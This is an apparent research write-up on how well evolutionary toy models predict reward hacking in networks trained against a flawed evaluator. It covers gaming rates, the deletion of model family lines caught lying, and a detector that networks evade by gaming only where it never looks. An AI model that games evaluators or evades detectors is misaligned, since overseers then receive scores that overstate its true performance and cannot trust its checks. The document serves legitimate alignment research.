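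To estimate ρ, the evaluator-value correlation, the experimenter can make several thousand slightly mutated copies of a starting network, calculate how much each copy's measured score and true value change, and correlate the two changes across copies. For very small mutations of equal size in all weights, ρ is the cosine similarity between the gradients of measured score and true value.

In the 20-bit task, 60% of items are unmarked. Another 20% are marked items on which bit 6 agrees with the right answer, and the final 20% are marked items on which it disagrees. Better accuracy on the disagreeing items raises true value and lowers the score, while better accuracy anywhere else raises both. If mutations affect accuracy in the three groups independently and by similar amounts, then

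ρ = (0.6² + 0.2² − 0.2²) / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.82

This figure depends on the network as well as the evaluator. Suppose a network has almost learned the majority rule, and mutations now change its accuracy on unmarked and agreeing items only a tenth as much as on disagreeing ones. The same calculation then gives −0.82. As a network runs out of ways to get better at the rule, its score gains come increasingly from gaming the evaluator, even though the evaluator has not changed.

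Eicher's basic simulation uses a fixed ρ. A forecast that kept ρ at 0.82 might predict too little gaming just because the experimenter measured the network early. The experimenter should still run the fixed-ρ version, since it follows Eicher's rules. A second version could let ρ change as U rises, using starting networks with 75%, 90% and 99% accuracy to estimate how it changes. The experimenter must choose the main forecast before seeing the results.

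The experimenter can estimate the supply of mutations from the same mutated copies. Each copy's mutation has a measured effect on the score and on true value, and the toy model can draw from these pairs instead of the bell curve from which Eicher draws beliefs. If gaming mutations are five times as common as honest ones of equal benefit, the toy model will include that imbalance. For neutral traits, the experimenter can mutate the starting networks for ten generations without selection and measure how quickly the traits weaken.

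The selection strength, β, has to match the scale of the score changes that mutations produce. In Eicher's simulation, the initial random replacement of beliefs changes a child's score by a standard deviation of about 0.02, so at β = 5 the product of the two is 0.1. If mutations change a network's score by only 0.005, β has to be 20 to give the same product. Using β = 5 in both would make selection among the networks a quarter as strong as in the simulation.

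Policy gradient has no β, but the earlier equivalence α = βσ² gives an approximate conversion. With β = 20 and mutations of size σ = 0.01, one generation of softmax selection corresponds to a gradient step of size 0.002. The conversion holds only for small mutations of equal size in every weight. The experimenter can use it to convert the toy model's generations into gradient steps before the runs begin, so that the timing forecast is fixed in advance.

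The toy model's share of deceptive beliefs still doesn't translate directly into a gaming rate. Its score and true value are easier to compare with a network's, provided the model uses the measured effects of mutations and starts from the network's score and true value. If it then forecasts a score of 80% and a true value of 85%, the equations for the 20-bit task give U = 90% and h = 30%, which provides a forecast of gaming to test in any of the network arms.

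### Deleting whole family lines

Some proposals for reducing gaming change the selection rule instead of the score. The LessWrong post *Family-line selection optimizer* suggests that when developers catch a model lying in a test, they should delete it along with all its ancestors and cousins, back to the start of the process. It argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model to avoid a behaviour only enough to escape punishment during training, and that deleting the whole family would create stronger pressure never to do it. It reports no results and only raises the possibility of future experiments.

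The argument has some merit when inspections rarely catch a fault. Suppose a family has 50 networks in each of 20 generations, each network is inspected once, and each of the 1,000 inspections has a 1% chance of catching a fault that the whole family shares. Deleting only the networks that fail would remove about ten, and the family would survive. Under the family rule, where one failure deletes the whole family, its chance of surviving all 1,000 inspections is about 1 in 23,000.

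The same severity applies to false alarms. If each inspection of an honest network has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a fault, an honest family survives only 37% of the time. At 0.5%, it survives less than 1% of the time. A fault that the test cannot detect carries no risk of elimination. According to the post, the process will eventually find a model that lies undetectably, but the hope is that it finds an honest one first.

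An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why discarding models that fail a misalignment test might work better than training models to pass it. In its example, 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, 90% of aligned models pass the test, and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If developers discard every model that fails and train a new one, half of the models that pass are aligned, because 9% of all attempts produce an aligned model that passes and 9% produce a misaligned one that passes. If they instead train the model to pass, they may only teach a misaligned model to avoid detection, which would leave the chance of alignment at 10%.

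Discarding takes between five and six attempts on average to get one pass, assuming that each attempt is independent. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes that assumption because attempts by the same community share ideas, data and blind spots, so repeated failures should lower confidence in the whole approach. The reply also points out that training on a test could produce more aligned models to begin with. This gain might outweigh the damage to the test, so neither strategy is always better.

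Family lines are less independent than fresh attempts. In a population under strong selection, one founder's descendants can take over within about ten generations, so deleting that family would delete the whole population. An experiment needs separate families that don't compete with each other for places, and it has to define where a family begins. If all the families come from one starting network, deleting a family back to its beginning would delete that network as well. Keeping the network would let the replacements inherit any gaming tendency it already had.

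The 20-bit task can test the proposal with a deliberately incomplete detector. Suppose the detector checks for gaming only on marked items with bit 8 set to 0. A network that games whenever bit 7 is 1 will eventually fail, but one that games only when bits 7 and 8 are both 1 will always pass. With perfect accuracy on unmarked items, the second network scores 90%, compared with 80% for an honest network. Once such a network appears, selection by score will favour it over the honest survivors.

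The experimenter can use this detector to compare three rules: deleting only the network that fails, deleting its whole family, and discarding everything and restarting from a newly trained network. A fourth arm, using policy-gradient training with a penalty for detected gaming, would provide the comparison that the original post makes only in words. All four arms need the same number of detector calls, and the final audit has to include items with bit 8 set to 1, which the detector never examines.

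## Which results would refute the toy models and which would support them

Suppose the toy model predicts that networks trained on the 20-bit task will follow bit 6 on 30% of the marked items, but networks trained with policy gradient follow it on 90%. The prediction could have failed for four reasons. Lists of beliefs may be a poor substitute for a network's weights. Gradient training may work differently from selection. The experimenter may have measured one of the model's inputs wrongly. Or the model may be right about populations of AI systems, which Eicher meant it to describe, but wrong about single training runs.

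### Tracing a failed forecast to its cause

The weight-evolution arm shows whether the lists of beliefs or the gradients are to blame, because it applies mutation and selection to the same weights that policy gradient trains. These are some possible results, as the share of marked items on which the networks follow bit 6:

| Toy model | Weight evolution | Policy gradient | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
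| 30% | 88% | 90% | The lists of beliefs do not behave like weights |
| 30% | 32% | 90% | Gradient training differs from selection |
| 30% | 60% | 90% | Both |
| 30% | 85% | 31% | Both, with errors that cancel out |

An experimenter who ran only the toy model and policy gradient would count the bottom row as a success.

Before attributing a wrong forecast to the lists of beliefs, the experimenter should check the inputs. Sampling error is unlikely to matter much. If the evaluator-value correlation, ρ, is estimated at 0.82 from 3,000 mutated copies of the network, its standard error is 0.006. A more likely problem is that ρ changes as the network learns. The experimenter can measure it again at several points in the weight-evolution run and rerun the toy model with the new values. If the forecast then moves from 30% to 88%, the original inputs caused the error. The corrected forecast doesn't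 count as a successful prediction, because it uses measurements from the run it is supposed to predict.

In the lineage arm, ten networks train briefly and then reproduce according to their scores. This arm tests whether the toy model describes populations rather than single training runs. If the model fails on single runs but accurately forecasts lineages that train on correct answers and are scored by the flawed evaluator only at selection, it is a model of populations, and people should use it only for them.

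When weight evolution and policy gradient disagree, the methods may have found separate solutions, or one may have gone further toward the same solution. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* describes a test that can help distinguish these cases. It blended the weights of an ES-trained network and a GRPO-trained one in different proportions, and the blends solved the training tasks about as well as the two originals. An experimenter could measure gaming across such blends. If gaming changes gradually and the score holds up, the two networks probably differ in degree, but if the score collapses halfway between them, they have probably found separate solutions.

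Small details of a simulation can also cause a mismatch. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) modified a large simulation called Sugarscape to reproduce Axelrod's simpler model, in which neighbouring villages copy each other's customs. The two were statistically indistinguishable in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the other, on a 20-by-20 grid, Axelrod's model settled into 16.25 cultural regions on average and Sugarscape into 9.23. The team had knowingly left one difference between the models because it seemed small. Sugarscape gave every village one turn per round, whereas Axelrod's model picked a village at random each time, so some acted repeatedly before others had acted at all. Changing this rule in Sugarscape removed the mismatch.

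### Which discrepancies matter

A difference in speed does not count against the toy model if a single conversion factor removes it, since generations and gradient steps are different units. Suppose gaming that starts at 1% takes over after 40 generations in the toy model and 2,000 steps under policy gradient, so one generation corresponds to 50 steps. If gaming starts at 0.1%, replicator-style selection needs about 60 generations, or 3,000 steps at that rate, while plain policy gradient would need about 18,800 steps. Different units cannot explain this mismatch, because each starting rate needs its own conversion factor.

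If a toy model predicts, for example, that 37% of a neutral trait will remain, but a gradient-trained network keeps nearly all of it, the model is unreliable for estimating how long a planted behaviour will last. The model could still be right that traits linked to a higher score outlast neutral ones and that penalised traits disappear soonest.

Other discrepancies would refute a toy model. It might get the sign wrong, forecasting that gaming will rise when it falls, or put conditions in the wrong order, which would lead a developer to choose the worse of two evaluators. The formula that Moya and colleagues derived for gaming's share of accepted answers shows how a wrong sign can arise. Suppose 30% of accepted answers are gaming. If every kind of answer has its own logit, the expression that determines the direction of change equals −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4, and gaming's share falls. In a network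 whose shared weights change the −1 to −0.4, the expression equals +0.2, and the share rises. A toy model whose only inputs are the starting shares has to make the same forecast for both networks.

A third result that would refute the toy model is gaming that depends on a cue none of the model's traits represents. For example, a network might follow bit 6 on 60% of the marked items where bit 12 is 1 and never on the others, although bit 12 has nothing to do with the credit. The average rate is 30%, so the toy model's forecast appears exactly right, but the rate would double if bit 12 were 1 on every later item. The audit should therefore check whether gaming varies with the bits that are supposed to be irrelevant.

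### Verdicts on the predictions

A prediction is risky if someone who rejects the toy model would expect a different result. The table lists the six numbered predictions and then two more forecasts from the same simulation.

| Prediction | Toy model expects | Supporting result | Refuting result | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Better evaluator | Less gaming | Gaming falls by about the forecast amount | Gaming rises | Low |
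| 2. Fixed, flawed test | Gaming rises, but less at high ρ | Rises of the forecast size and order | Gaming falls, or rises most at high ρ | Moderate |
| 3. Stronger selection, no new variation | Same outcome, reached sooner | Gaming stays within a preset margin | Gaming depends on strength even after runs settle | High |
| 4. Stronger selection, new variation | Score rises and true value lags | True value moves as the measured supply of mutations implies | True value moves the other way | Moderate |
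| 5. Gaming that costs capability | Gaming disappears above a certain cost | It disappears near the calculated cost | It persists far above that cost | Moderate |
| 6. Hidden traits | Linked outlast neutral, neutral outlast penalised; selection strength does not affect neutral traits | Same order, and equal neutral retention after equal generations | Order reversed, or neutral retention depends on strength | Low for the order, higher for the rest |
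| Spread between seeds | A definite spread, from the same inputs | Similar spread in the networks | Spread half or twice as large | High |
| Combined changes to the test | More improvement than from any one change | Gaming falls and true value rises with no loss of score | No advantage over the best single change | High |

Finding less gaming with a better evaluator would only weakly support the toy models, because almost any account of training predicts it. Eicher calls the corresponding simulation result "relatively trivial".

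The forecast that selection strength won't change the outcome without new variation is much bolder, because someone who knew only that selection by a flawed test spreads gaming would expect harder selection to spread more of it. Testing the forecast by evolving weights without mutation mainly checks that the program works, since the best founder should win at any strength. A gradient-trained version is harder to build because each gradient step can create new behaviour. The experimenter could freeze 50 founder networks and use policy gradient to train only a selector, which learns which founder should answer. A higher learning rate then acts like stronger selection. The prediction holds if the selector reaches the same outcome at every rate, and fails if the outcome depends on the rate, for example because a high rate locks the selector onto a founder that was lucky early on.

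When gaming reduces capability, the 20-bit task gives an exact threshold for when gaming still raises the measured score. Following bit 6 on all the marked items instead of none adds 0.2 to the score. If doing so also lowers accuracy on unmarked items by c, the score falls by 0.6c, so gaming produces a net gain only while c is below one third. The experimenter could impose this loss by adding noise to the network's answers as its reliance on bit 6 grows. A result close to the threshold would support the toy models only moderately, because any method that reliably finds the highest score should produce it.

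The spread between seeds is a stronger test than the average, because two models can agree on an average for different reasons. In Eicher's simulation, the spread comes mostly from the length of the lists. If one founder takes over and each of its 50 beliefs has a probability p of being deceptive, the standard deviation of its deceptive share is roughly √(p(1 − p)/50). For the runs that ended at 0.318 and 0.553, this gives 6.6 and 7.0 percentage points, and Eicher reports 6.3 and 7.5. Lists of 500 beliefs would give only about 2 points. A network has no natural list length, so for the test to be valid, the experimenter has to fix one beforehand, perhaps by matching the spread of scores among the founders, and not adjust it afterwards.

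The combined changes are risky because new questions alone lowered true value in Eicher's simulation but were part of its most successful combination. Experiments with weight evolution can test all eight combinations of mutation, new questions and a better evaluator. Gradient training always produces new variation, so experiments with it can test only the four combinations of new questions and a better evaluator.

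### A rival forecast without evolution

The toy model also has to predict the results more accurately than a much simpler forecast, which is that training will not change the share of accepted answers that are wrong on any item. The experimenter measures this share before training by sampling answers from the starting network. The simpler forecast uses only the evaluator's errors on answers the network already gives, and leaves out mutation, inheritance and selection strength.

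Zhang (2026) tested such a forecast in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Before training a model with 1.5 billion weights, Zhang took 16 of its answers to each programming task and ran them through the task's original tests, usually about three, and a larger suite of about a hundred. A task's leakiness was the share of answers passing the original tests that failed the larger suite. Zhang then trained the model with GRPO on 250 tasks, for 400 steps in each of five runs, rewarding it for passing the original tests. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded answers on each task that failed the larger suite. Across all tasks, that share rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The correlations for two other model families were 0.81 and 0.70.

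Not all of these answers were gaming, or even wrong. Zhang checked every one from the main model, classed about 48% as genuinely wrong code, and attributed most of the rest to other causes, such as faults in the larger suite. The replicator equation also keeps gaming's share of accepted answers constant when right and wrong answers earn the same reward. The result is still awkward for the toy models, because an evolutionary forecast would have been about right here but would have added no information beyond what 16 samples per task already gave.

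The rival forecast, which uses measurements taken before training, is less accurate when training makes wrong answers more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. Before training, Zhou estimated the probability that an answer would be both wrong and accepted by multiplying the share of wrong answers by the rate at which the judge accepted them. This estimate correctly ranked different settings by how severe the problem would become, but it underestimated the severity. The probability rose from about 51% before training (0.79 × 0.65) to 72% afterwards (0.80 × 0.91). Forecasting that 21-point rise would have given a toy model some support.

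Training can also produce new failures. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models converged on templates that earned high rewards whatever the input. When the reward depended only on the format of answers to questions about charts, it rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. An audit of the starting model would miss a template that the model had never used.

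Another rival, from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), predicts only the direction of change. It subtracts the evaluator's rate of accepting wrong answers from its rate of accepting right ones. Under the paper's model of GRPO, wrong answers die out if the difference is positive and take over if it is negative. In the 20-bit task, the evaluator credits the right answer on 80% of items and the wrong one on 20%, so the difference is +0.6 and gaming should die out. But on marked items where bit 6 disagrees with the right answer, the difference is −1. A network that can recognise those items can learn to game them while answering the rest correctly. The formula could therefore give the wrong prediction if the experimenter applies it to the average across all items.

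The most informative conditions are those where the toy model and its rival make different predictions. One such comparison starts with networks that are 75%, 90% and 99% accurate and don't yet use bit 6. Before training, 5%, 2% and 0.2% of their answers are wrong but receive credit, so the rival predicts the most gaming from the least accurate network. A toy model that lets ρ change with accuracy should predict the opposite after equal numbers of evaluator calls, because a network that already follows the honest rule almost perfectly has few ways to raise its score other than gaming.

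The comparison is fair only if the rival has as much data as the toy model. Some of Zhang's tasks appeared to have no leaks because the untrained model had passed the original tests only a few times. If a task has four passing answers and all are correct, the true rate of wrong answers among those that pass could still be as high as 60%.

The experimenter can then compare the average errors of the two forecasts. If the toy model misses by 6 points and the rival by 12, the result would support the toy model. If both miss by 6, the result would not support it, even if its forecasts look accurate.

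### How close counts as agreement

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three levels of agreement between simulations. Numerical identity means exactly the same results, which nobody should expect when chance is involved. Distributional equivalence means the results of many runs are statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence means both simulations show the same pattern, for example that gaming falls as ρ rises. Sugarscape at first failed the distributional standard on the 20-by-20 grid but passed the relational one, because both simulations had fewer regions on that grid than on a 10-by-10 one.

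The standard a toy model must meet depends on how it will be used. Relational equivalence is enough for choosing between two evaluators. Relying on a forecast of 30% gaming requires the model's numbers to match the experiment's, including their spread.

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to establish that agreement. It checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, and a small experiment rules out very little. Axtell and colleagues point out that this gives investigators an incentive to use few runs when they want two models to look alike.

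*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains equivalence testing for psychologists. The method puts the burden of proof on the claim of agreement. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference above the margin in either direction. With a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

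If the true difference is zero, Lakens gives the approximate number of runs needed in each arm as

n = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² / (margin / standard deviation)²

For a 5% error rate, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting agreement, z₂ is 1.282, which leaves 10% in one tail, half of the 20% chance of missing agreement. If the margin is 10 percentage points and the gaming rate has a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds, then n = 2 × 2.927² / 0.667² ≈ 38.5, so each arm needs about 39 seeds. Comparing a network arm with the toy model needs only about 20 seeds, because the experimenter can run the toy model thousands of times and know its average almost exactly.

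With a standard deviation of 15 points and a margin of 10, the verdicts might look like this:

| Seeds per arm | Observed difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 2 points | −4 to 8 | Agreement |
| 39 | 6 points | 0 to 12 | Undetermined |
| 39 | 20 points | 14 to 26 | Disagreement |
| 200 | 5 points | 2.5 to 7.5 | Agreement, despite a real difference |

An inconclusive result neither supports nor refutes a toy model. Zhang's follow-up to the GRPO experiment extended training to 800 steps in two model families and found no growth in wrongly rewarded answers. The runs for one family were precise enough to count as evidence against growth. The runs for the other would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time, so Zhang calls that result an underpowered non-detection.

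The figure of 39 seeds per arm is sensitive to its assumptions. If the true difference is 5 points, an experiment of that size will show agreement only 43% of the time, and 112 seeds per arm are needed for an 80% chance. The standard deviation also has to be estimated, and a small pilot estimates it poorly. If a pilot with five seeds gives a standard deviation of 15 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 43, which would require between 14 and more than 300 seeds per arm. A value of 43 is realistic because it would occur if a quarter of the runs gamed every item and the rest never gamed.

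A margin of 10 points is also too wide for some of the predictions. In Eicher's setup without mutation, the expected rise in the deceptive share is about 8 points at ρ = 0. A network with no rise at all would fall within 10 points of that forecast, so the toy model would pass even though the predicted rise didn't happen. A margin of 4 points would distinguish the predicted rise from no rise, but it takes 241 seeds per arm. Testing conditions where the toy model forecasts a large effect may need fewer seeds.

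Finally, a correct model can fail if it has to pass many tests. With eight independent tests and an 80% chance of passing each, it would pass them all only 17% of the time. An 80% chance of passing all eight requires a 97% chance on each, or about 67 seeds per arm if all eight are equivalence tests with the 10-point margin. Zhang had a similar problem when a planned check of the audit failed and the failure could have been predicted from the plan's own numbers. After that, Zhang required every check to have a published calculation showing that a sound instrument would pass it at least 80% of the time.

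### Whether refitting can rescue any toy model

A defender of a toy model can explain almost any failed forecast by changing an input. If the model forecast 30% gaming and the experiment produced 90%, the defender can say that gaming mutations may have been more common than the experimenter thought. A toy model with enough adjustable inputs can be fitted to every result afterward without having predicted any of them.

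Some refitting should be allowed, because a good model may have one bad input. A reasonable rule is to still count the original failure and treat the refitted model as a new one, which has to predict a condition not used in the refit. For instance, the experimenter might run the 20-bit task with the evaluator's flaw affecting 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of items. The model's defender may adjust it to fit the first three results but must record a forecast for 40% before seeing the fourth.

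One successful forecast could be luck. If the gaming rate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, a forecast with a margin of 10 points either side would be right about 20% of the time, and two independent forecasts would both be right about 4% of the time. The refitted model should also do better than a straight line through the three known results, since a line may extrapolate well without modelling evolution. The rival forecast should be refitted in the same way.

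Revisions are more trustworthy if they can only weaken the claim. Zhang changed the rules several times while classifying the answers that had wrongly earned rewards, and the share of genuinely wrong code fell from 69% to 60% and then 48%. Each change added a reason not to count code as wrong, so none could have raised the figure. If defenders of a toy model can adjust its inputs in either direction, their revisions could also strengthen their claim and are less trustworthy.

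### What small networks can say about large ones

The other main objection is that a small network on a 20-bit task may behave nothing like a large language model. This is a good reason not to generalise from a success, but it is a weaker defence of the toy models if they fail, because they contain only copying, variation and selection by score, none of which depends on network size. If their predictions have the wrong sign in a simple setting that meets their assumptions, a defender has to name the feature of large networks that would correct the sign and test whether it does.

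Published results suggest that some coarse patterns carry over between models, but finer ones may not. Zhou trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Untrained judges accepted between 44% and 65% of the models' wrong answers before the models were trained, and about 90% for all three afterwards. The judges' pass rates exceeded the models' true accuracy by an amount that depended mainly on how many wrong answers each model initially gave.

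In Zhang's experiment, leakiness predicted the wrongly rewarded answers in all three model families, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights. But on new tasks with leaky tests, models trained on the larger suite did 1.6 points better in one family and 1.4 points worse in another. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

The experimenter can test the effect of size by repeating the design with networks of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 weights. If the toy model's error stays the same at all three sizes, a test on a small language model is a sensible next step. If the error grows with size, for example from 5 points to 10 and then 20, that is enough reason not to extend the forecast to large networks.
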